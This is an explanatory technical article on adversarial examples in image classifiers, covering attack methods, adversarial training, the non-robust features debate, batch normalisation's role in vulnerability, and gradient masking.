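# Changing a Vision Network's Architecture to Find the Features Behind Its Adversarial Blind Spots

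## Adversarial examples and the meaning of a responsible feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a set of numbers, and returns a label such as "horse" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that do simple arithmetic using millions of weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels a set of example pictures correctly. On many standard tests these networks do as well as people, but they make a kind of mistake that people don't. Someone with access to the network can make it mislabel a photograph by changing the photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Much of the research on these errors is about preventing them. A smaller part is about finding where in the network they come from, by rebuilding part of the network or attaching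 an analysis tool to it and observing what changes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but left about half of the labels correct. The adversarial changes also worked, at lower rates, on networks with other layer sizes and networks trained on different images, so a quirk of one training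 run could not explain them. They concluded that these networks have "intrinsic blind spots".

The blind spot metaphor fits loosely, because a driver's blind spot hides something that is there, while these networks respond to something a person cannot see. The phrase now covers both excess sensitivity, in which the output reacts to changes that should not matter, and excess invariance, in which the output hardly changes even when a person would now see a different object in the picture. Most of the field's definitions and scores concern excess sensitivity.

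### Why a small budget is enough

To study the problem, researchers first fix how much an attacker may change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. For an image x and a classifier f, the attacker may choose any x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) differs from f(x) although a person would still give the original label. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value a little. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and an L2 budget lets the attacker spend everything on one spot.

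The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Its usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞, which is eight brightness levels out of 255, and 0.5 in L2. These allow quite different changes to an image. Moving every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the common L∞ budget is 4/255.

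Why should so little be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a piece of arithmetic. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who wants to raise the total increases every input that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the products then move the same way, and the total moves by

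ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, the score can move by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, which is about 0.96. A picture that scored +0.5 can drop to −0.46 and change class, although no input has moved by more than about 3% of its range.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes to the score mostly cancel. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of the shift the attacker causes. The number of inputs matters as much as the direction of each change. With ten inputs instead of 3,072, even the best attack moves the score by only 0.003.

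In a deep network, which has no single list of weights, the gradient gives the rate at which the training loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) rises with each input. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the sign of the weight with the sign of the gradient and called this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the method raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

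The success of this one-step attack made the linear explanation popular, but it explains linear networks better than deep ones. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear only inside each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, with more boundaries along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still proves that many invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not identify what went wrong inside a particular deep network.

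### Attacks, training and robust accuracy

If the gradient changes along the way, one large step is a crude attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard alternative. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the update

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

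Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. If a step moves an input value beyond the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests, but does not prove, that other attacks using only gradients will not produce much higher losses.

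Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack must be stated because accuracy varies with it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Every robust accuracy figure is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

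They had obtained that network by adversarial training, which replaces the usual goal of low loss on the training images with low loss on the worst permitted version of each:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the procedure attacks each batch of images with PGD, computes the loss on the attacked images, updates the weights, and then attacks again. The network's architecture matters here because small networks trained this way ended up giving every image the same label, and Mądry and colleagues needed wider layers to get useful results.

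Progress since then has been slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, some with access to the network's internals and some without. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The highest confirmed score under attack is 73.71%, from a network that scores 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that network on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

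*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a review of 186 robust networks, reports a higher best score of 75.28%. The top network is the one from Bartoldson and colleagues with an extra operator from *MeanSparse* (2024), applied after training to make its internal activations sparser. It scored 78.21% under a 50-step PGD attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It scored only 73.10%, below the unmodified network, under an attack that substitutes a smooth approximation wherever the operator makes the gradient unreliable. This is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack's gradients fail, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Anyone who alters an architecture to study robustness runs this risk.

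Two other papers report more than 76%. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reaches 76.4% by adding a new final layer to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, but under an attack protocol Wang designed. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reach 76.63% without adversarial training, using a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. Because of this randomness, the network needs a different version of AutoAttack, and they warn against comparing the result directly with the leaderboard. The safest figure for the current best is therefore a little under 74%.

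The highest achievable robust accuracy may be below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The perturbation budget only approximates the set of changes that should not affect the label, and some changes within it should.

A network with a high score may also draw the lines between categories in different places than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority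 view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average is near chance partly because of the design, since a person's choice had to match exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers. The results for 17 other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The experiment does not measure excess invariance directly, but it shows that a network can be stable within a small perturbation budget and still have category boundaries quite unlike people's.

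### Three things called a feature

In the linear example, all 3,072 inputs were responsible, each contributing about 0.0003. A useful diagnosis needs units larger than single pixel values. Such larger units are usually called "features", a term researchers use in at least three ways.

A feature can be a pattern in the input, such as a striped texture, the outline of an ear, or a faint regularity that no person would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues call each input value a feature. Some patterns predict the label well on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse the link. These are called non-robust features. An experimenter tests a pattern's role by editing the picture.

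A feature can also be a part of the network. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. In layers without this spatial arrangement, the equivalent of a channel is a single neuron, or unit. An experimenter can overwrite one channel and leave the others alone.

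The most abstract usage treats a feature as a direction in activation space. A layer with 512 units turns each picture into 512 numbers, which fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues write the layer's activation vector h as approximately a sum,

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

in which each v is the direction for one property of the picture and each a is how strongly that property is present. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. M can exceed the number of dimensions, a condition known as superposition, and the directions then cannot all be perpendicular. Here an experimenter intervenes by adding or subtracting a multiple of v.

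The choice between neurons and directions goes back to the paper that introduced adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated individual units, and those that most strongly activated random mixtures of units, or random directions. Both sets looked coherent. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, one unit responded to white flowers, and one random direction responded to white dogs. They inferred that meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units. Their evidence is a judgement by eye about the top few images for each unit or direction, so it shows that inspecting images this way does not distinguish units from random directions, but not that units carry no meaning of their own.

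### Why change is not responsibility

Suppose an experimenter has settled on channels and compares a network's activations on a clean picture and on its adversarial version. Some channels will have changed a great deal, and it is tempting to name those as the culprits. An invented example with two channels, A and B, shows the mistake. Let the network's preference for the correct class over its nearest rival be

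0.1 × A + 4 × B

and let this margin be +1.0 on the clean picture. The attack lowers A by 3 and B by 0.3. Channel A has changed ten times as much. But its change costs the correct class only 0.3, while the change in B costs 1.2, and together they bring the margin to −0.5, an error.

An intervention separates the two by changing one internal part while holding the rest fixed. Restoring A to its clean value in the attacked network raises the margin only to −0.2, so the answer is still wrong. Restoring B instead raises it to +0.7, and the answer is right. Conversely, copying the attacked value of B into the clean network lowers the margin to −0.2 and produces the error, while copying the attacked value of A leaves it at +0.7. In this network B is responsible for the error and A is not, though ranking them by amount of change would put A first.

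Interventions are harder to interpret in real networks. A channel late in the network may change only because an earlier one did, so restoring it corrects the output without showing where the error began. If two channels can each cause the error on their own, restoring only one won't correct it. Overwriting an activation can also put the network in a state that no real picture produces, which makes its response hard to interpret. These are reasons to intervene in both directions and on groups of channels rather than going back to correlations. Stevinson and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they defend the idea that features are directions. They argue that changing activity along a direction changes the output, which shows that the network uses the direction and that the direction isn't merely correlated with the output.

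### What a change of architecture can test

Overwriting an activation leaves the network's design alone. Changing the design is a larger intervention, and researchers do it for different purposes.

Sometimes the aim of changing an architecture is to make a feature readable. The last layer of most classifiers is already readable because the score for each class, called its logit, is a weighted sum of the activations below, so the weights give each activation's exact contribution. Stevinson and colleagues study this layer because they can take the class directions straight from its weights, without a search method that adds its own errors. In earlier layers, nonlinear steps mix the contributions together, so a designer who wants the same clarity there has to build the network differently. The result is a new network, and findings about it may not hold for the original.

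Wang instead tried to remove a suspected cause, the standard final layer, which multiplies activations by weights and so can magnify small shifts. The replacement layer measures the distance to a typical point for each class. In an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a very small perturbation collapsed with the standard layer but stayed high with the distance layer. In an adversarially trained ImageNet network, however, a plain distance layer lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang also found that one early variant appeared robust because of gradient masking. The final layer may contribute to the problem in some networks, but these results do not show that it is the general cause.

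Showing that a new component helps is even weaker evidence of what was wrong with the old design. Habibi and colleagues found that their oscillator network reached 64.98% robust accuracy without its special pretraining, while a standard network with the same pretraining had robustness near zero. The oscillators clearly matter to the result, but the comparison does not show which feature of the standard network caused its errors.

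Architectural changes can also control how a network stores its features. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer, called a dimensional bottleneck, just before the final layer of an image classifier. For a task with 100 classes, they reduced its width from 100 dimensions to as few as 20, which forced the class directions to overlap more. A narrower layer also leaves less room for other information, so a fall in robust accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the overlap was responsible. The researchers therefore first used the geometry of the overlapping directions to predict which way a successful attack should push the activations, then compared that prediction with the attacks that PGD found.

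## Predictive but fragile features and the effect of batch normalisation

The bottleneck experiment starts from the idea that a network becomes fragile because of how it stores its features. An older and better-known account attributes the fragility to which features the network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples to non-robust features in ordinary photographs. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns these features along with the ones people use, such as ears and tails.

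If that account is right, a component that helps a network learn faint patterns should also make it easier to attack. Batch normalisation, a layer in most convolutional networks, is a plausible candidate, and several groups have removed it, replaced it or retrained only its parameters. The interpretation of their results depends on how accurate the account is, and critics have disputed nearly every part of it.

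### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into one number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. In a deep network, they treat the activations of the last hidden layer as the features, because the logits are weighted sums of those activations. They rescale every feature to mean zero and variance one across the data, and label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1.

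A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and their labels. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this remains true after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

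A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but its average correlation with the true label becomes negative under attack, so it then points to the wrong class.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for a feature that is just a weighted sum of pixels. Let a be the list of weights and s the standard deviation of the sum across the data. Under an L2 budget ε, the usefulness that survives an attack is

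E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖ / s

Two such features might each have weights of length 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the label. If ε is 0.5 and pictures vary along the first feature's direction with a standard deviation of 5, the attack lowers that feature's correlation by 0.5/5 = 0.1, to 0.5. If pictures vary along the second feature's direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attack lowers its correlation by 1.0, to −0.4. The two features are equally good on clean pictures, but the second is fragile because it depends on a faint signal, and the rescaling that makes the signal usable also amplifies the attacker's change.

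Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified dataset in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. An ordinarily trained classifier divides its weight on each direction by the variance σ² along it, so directions with little variance get large weights. Adversarial training, in a slightly relaxed form, produces the weights that would be right if the variance were

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

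where λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 1, a variance of 25 becomes about 27 and the weight on that direction falls by 7%. A variance of 0.25 becomes 1.64 and the weight falls by 85%. In this model, then, adversarial training turns down the fragile directions and leaves the others almost alone.

However, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the general definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that has the same value on all real images and differs only on inputs very close to them. Goh similarly pointed out that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although nothing predictive in it is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition allows such mixtures, but base their argument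 on experiments that would have had different results if the only useful, non-robust features were such mixtures.

### Two rewritten training sets

Photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues modified the CIFAR-10 training images and examined what a network trained from scratch on them learned.

To filter out non-robust features, they first trained a network adversarially. For every training image x, they picked another training image at random and used 1,000 gradient steps to change its pixels so that it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the new image x's label. Anything the robust network does not respond to should still come from the random starting image, and so should carry no information about the label. They then trained a new network on these images without any attacks. As a control, they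 repeated the procedure using activations from an ordinarily trained network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's activations | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
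| Rebuilt from a robust network's activations | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under attack from zero to 21.85% at the larger budget, still far below the 70.90% that adversarial training achieves.

The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. It went as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t and run PGD for 100 steps within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network classifies the image as t.
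3. Save the altered image with the label t. To a person, it is now a picture of a cat with the label "deer".
4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

When the targets were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

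A stricter version relabelled every image as the next class on the list, so all cats became "deer" and all birds became "cats". A network that learned the visible shape of a cat from these images would call a clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes. To label a clean cat correctly, it must have learned a faint cat pattern from altered pictures of birds, and that pattern must also be present in photographs of real cats.

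This also answers Goh's point about mixtures. In a mixture, the attack would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label. A network trained on the result would then fail on clean photographs.

### The argument and its critics

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations carry information about the target class that also holds for clean photographs, that ordinary networks rely on this information, and that standard attacks succeed by altering it. They also argue that the information is a property of the data, so repairing one model's defects will not remove the problem. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several critical comments on the paper, together with the original team's replies, in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

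An obvious objection to the claim that perturbations carry real information is that they contain weak traces of ordinary, robust features, and that the new network learns from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on only ten linear features, all provably robust. Trained on the images with random targets, it reached 23.5% on the clean test set. The matching CIFAR-10 figure for the new network is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses, which is for ImageNet. Leakage therefore explains at least a third of the random-target result, and nonlinear features might explain more. Trained on the images with shifted labels, the same classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, so the objection doesn't undermine the 43.7% result from shifted labels, which is the one to rely on.

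Wallace (2019) raised a different doubt in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showing that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network for only two epochs (passes through the data), to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 images it had mislabeled, without modifying them. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace attributes this to the labels leaking information about the network that produced them, which is a form of distillation.

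Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect also occurs between different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights and must be learning the same features, as they had claimed. Their better evidence comes from Nakkiran, who built a training set whose labels also matched the first network's outputs, but from which a new network learned almost nothing about the true classes. If matching labels were enough, a network trained on that set should have learned the true classes too.

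A network's ability to learn faint patterns when the visible ones mislead it does not prove that ordinary networks rely on them when both agree. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network trained on shifted labels against both the true labels and the shifted ones. It matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2% of the time, so the faint patterns had outweighed the visible objects. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, it matched the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted ones 65.5% of the time.

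This preference is less stable than the replies suggest. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new network matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted ones 40.4%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The faint patterns contributed in every case, but the attack determined whether they dominated.

The filtered training set is more direct evidence because it removes the suspected cause from the data, but later work has weakened this evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the images and attacked the resulting network within an L∞ budget of 4/255. The network's accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6%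 for adversarial training. The paper attributes the shortfall to non-robust features that the filtering left in. That explanation would preserve the theory, but it would also mean that the experiment failed to make the clean separation between robust and non-robust features that its argument requires.

**That attacks succeed by altering it.** Nakkiran showed that some don't. The trick was to look for a perturbation that fools one network but leaves ten others, identical except for their random starting weights, with the right answer. In symbols, the attack minimises

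L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target class and y the true one. Within an L∞ budget of 8/255, this fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD managed 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. The perturbations fooled their target without carrying anything that another network could learn from. Nakkiran calls such cases bugs.

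Engstrom and colleagues, the original team, did not dispute this. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many do, and that fixing bugs will therefore not be enough. They also note that the perturbations that failed to transfer were exactly the ones networks could not learn from. This fits their earlier experiment, in which they trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture did on clean photographs, the more often attacks on the original network transferred to it.

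How common are the bugs? Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this by training four more copies of the attacked network from new starting weights. For each successful attack, they compared the copies' average output on the clean and the altered picture:

score = JS(clean, altered) / typical JS between clean pictures of the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score near 0 means the change affected little beyond the attacked network, and a score of 1 means the copies responded as if to a real picture of the other class. Attacks limited to small changes produced a sizable share of bugs, while those allowed larger changes mostly altered features the copies shared. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed changes of about 32/255 to alter their predictive features substantially.

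The measure assumes that retrained copies learn the same features, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge. A predictive pattern that only one copy happened to learn would count as a bug. But they have separate evidence that the two types differ. They gave altered pictures the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

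A network can become fragile through training even when its data allow a robust solution. Nakkiran showed this with a dataset in which no direction is inherently fragile. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its predictions on almost every test image. Stopping after one epoch gave a robust network.

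Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They rebuilt images from an ordinary classifier's activations and trained networks on them in three ways that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images. The ratio for the worst method on CIFAR-10 was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, supervised training on the non-robust images kept 0.645 of its usual accuracy, but contrastive learning kept only 0.074. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures,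 but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. I would not go as far as their title does, because a shortcut that works on clean test photographs is still a predictive feature that an attacker can use against a supervised classifier. But their finding counts against treating the features as a fixed property of the photographs that any learner will find. Engstrom and colleagues had already written in 2019 that some features that generalise well might be learnable only by certain architectures.

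### What batch normalisation does

That possibility turns the dispute into one about network design. A batch normalisation layer works on one channel at a time. During training it takes the channel's values h across a batch of images, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value with

γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

The constant c prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. After training, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ² collected along the way, so it multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. The layer makes training faster and less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

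Batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation, the same step that made the faint feature fragile in Goh's formula. If a channel has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the layer multiplies its values by about 20 before applying γ, so a perturbation that moves the channel by 0.05 moves the normalised value by a full unit. Later layers can then use the faint channel as easily as a strong one. This is a reason to expect batch normalisation to have an effect, but it isn't proof, because γ can undo the amplification.

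### Taking the layer out

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked both versions with 20 steps of PGD. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, did the same with other networks and attack budgets. In the table, VGG-8 is a plain stack of eight layers, the ResNets add shortcuts between layers, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

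| Study | Network and data | Attack budget | Clean accuracy, without → with the layer | Accuracy under attack, without → with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG-8, SVHN | L∞ 0.03 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.03 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| Galloway and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.03 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
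| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | L2 0.25 | 92.2% → 95.6% | 29.2% → 9.2% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | L2 0.25 | 71.6% → 76.5% | 28.0% → 19.5% |

In every row, batch normalisation raises clean accuracy and lowers accuracy under attack. Galloway and colleagues rescaled their images to unit variance, so their budget of 0.03 probably allows a smaller change than 8/255 on raw pixels. That would explain why ordinarily trained networks score as high as 52.9% under attack.

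Batch normalisation worsens an existing vulnerability, but removing it does not make a network robust. In tests by Benz and colleagues, a 16-layer VGG network's accuracy on ImageNet under an L∞ budget of 1/255 fell to 1.79% without the layer and 0.55% with it. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the layer does not guarantee fragility either, since networks that contain it gain some robustness from the filtered training images.

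Galloway and colleagues attribute the harm to lost information. Forcing every channel to the same mean and variance erases differences in size that would help to separate clear pictures from ambiguous ones, and it makes each image's representation depend on the rest of its batch. That dependence can't fully explain the harm, because Benz and colleagues found similar fragility with layer, group and instance normalisation, which compute their averages within a single image. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was 7.2%, 6.4% and 10.8% with these methods, about as low as the 9.2% with batch normalisation. The version with layer normalisation was also less accurate on clean images than the network with no normalisation, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't explain its fragility.

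### Separating usefulness from robustness

Benz and colleagues suggest that normalisation shifts a network towards non-robust features. Robust accuracy alone cannot show this, because it falls both when a network has learned fewer useful features and when a larger share of them is fragile. They therefore measure usefulness by clean accuracy, and robustness by how steady the gradient is:

LIGS = average of cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + ν, y) )

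Local input gradient similarity (LIGS) measures how closely the input gradient keeps its direction when a small random change ν is added to the image. A value of 1 means that the direction stays the same. In ordinary training, LIGS fell over time and was lower throughout with batch normalisation. In adversarial training, LIGS stayed close to 1, and batch normalisation made no difference to it or to robust accuracy. Width, depth and the choice of optimiser had little effect.

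LIGS is a doubtful measure of feature robustness, though, because it measures how close to linear the loss surface is. A linear classifier has the same gradient direction everywhere and so gets a perfect score of 1, yet linear classifiers are a standard example of vulnerability to small input changes. Benz and colleagues did find that training a network to raise LIGS also raised its robust accuracy, but a low value does not show which features the network uses.

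Their experiments with rewritten datasets are better evidence. On the relabelled images with random targets, a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, while one with it began to learn after about 25 epochs. They also built images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. With batch normalisation, the network matched the robust features about 80% of the time within a few epochs, then largely stopped following them as it learned the non-robust ones. Without batch normalisation, it followed the robust features throughout.

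This is close to what the theory predicts, and it tests the link between the layer and the features more directly than a fall in robust accuracy does. Another possible explanation is that normalisation helps with any hard training problem, including learning faint patterns. Benz and colleagues looked at two other training aids, shortcuts between layers and Fixup, which is a careful choice of starting weights. Shortcuts had little lasting effect on LIGS, and Fixup left it higher than batch normalisation did. This suggests that easier training is not enough to cause the shift, although the evidence again relies on LIGS.

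### Retraining only the normalisation layers

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, asked instead how much robustness batch normalisation layers could restore. They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-20, froze all its filters, and adversarially trained only the batch normalisation layers, whose scales and shifts make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. A "feature" here is a channel, which the layer can strengthen or weaken without changing its filter.

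On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to about 70%. Full adversarial training of the same architecture gave 41.6% under attack and 82.3% on clean images. Updating only the running averages did almost nothing, and updating only the scales and shifts gave 14.7% under attack but ruined clean accuracy. When the frozen filters were random instead of trained, the method reached 2.0%.

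So channels from a fragile network can support a moderately robust one if tuning changes how strongly each contributes. The channel multipliers fell on average, and Walter and colleagues infer that the tuning had switched off some of the fragile channels. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and switching off only those channels would test it. The gap between 29.5% and 41.6% suggests that full adversarial training produces some features that ordinary training does not.

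### Gradient masking and fair comparisons

All these comparisons assume that the attack works equally well on each network. Gradient masking can break that assumption, most clearly when the logits are rescaled, which requires no new component. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2 logits, and all the logits are then multiplied by 100. The network still gives every possible image the same label, so it is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong classes, which is now around e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. PGD therefore never moves from its starting point, and the network appears robust.

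Rounding steps inside a network have a similar effect because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and random components change the gradient's direction at each step of the attack. In an adaptive attack, the tester tailors the method to the particular network. For the inflated logits, the tester would divide them by 100 or work directly on the difference between them. For a rounding step, the tester would substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and for random components, the tester would average over many runs. The tester then adds attack steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and checks the result with attacks that need no gradient.

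Gradient masking could distort the batch normalisation results in either direction. A less steady gradient makes PGD less effective, so networks with batch normalisation may be even weaker than they look. Networks without it might have larger logits and look stronger than they are. Galloway and colleagues say their tests are not a formal security evaluation, but they also tested the networks with random noise, which requires no gradient. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered accuracy under this noise from 79% to 73% for VGG-8 and from 69% to 58% for WideResNet. On ImageNet, the noise results were mixed, but attacks transferred from other networks gave similar results to direct attacks.

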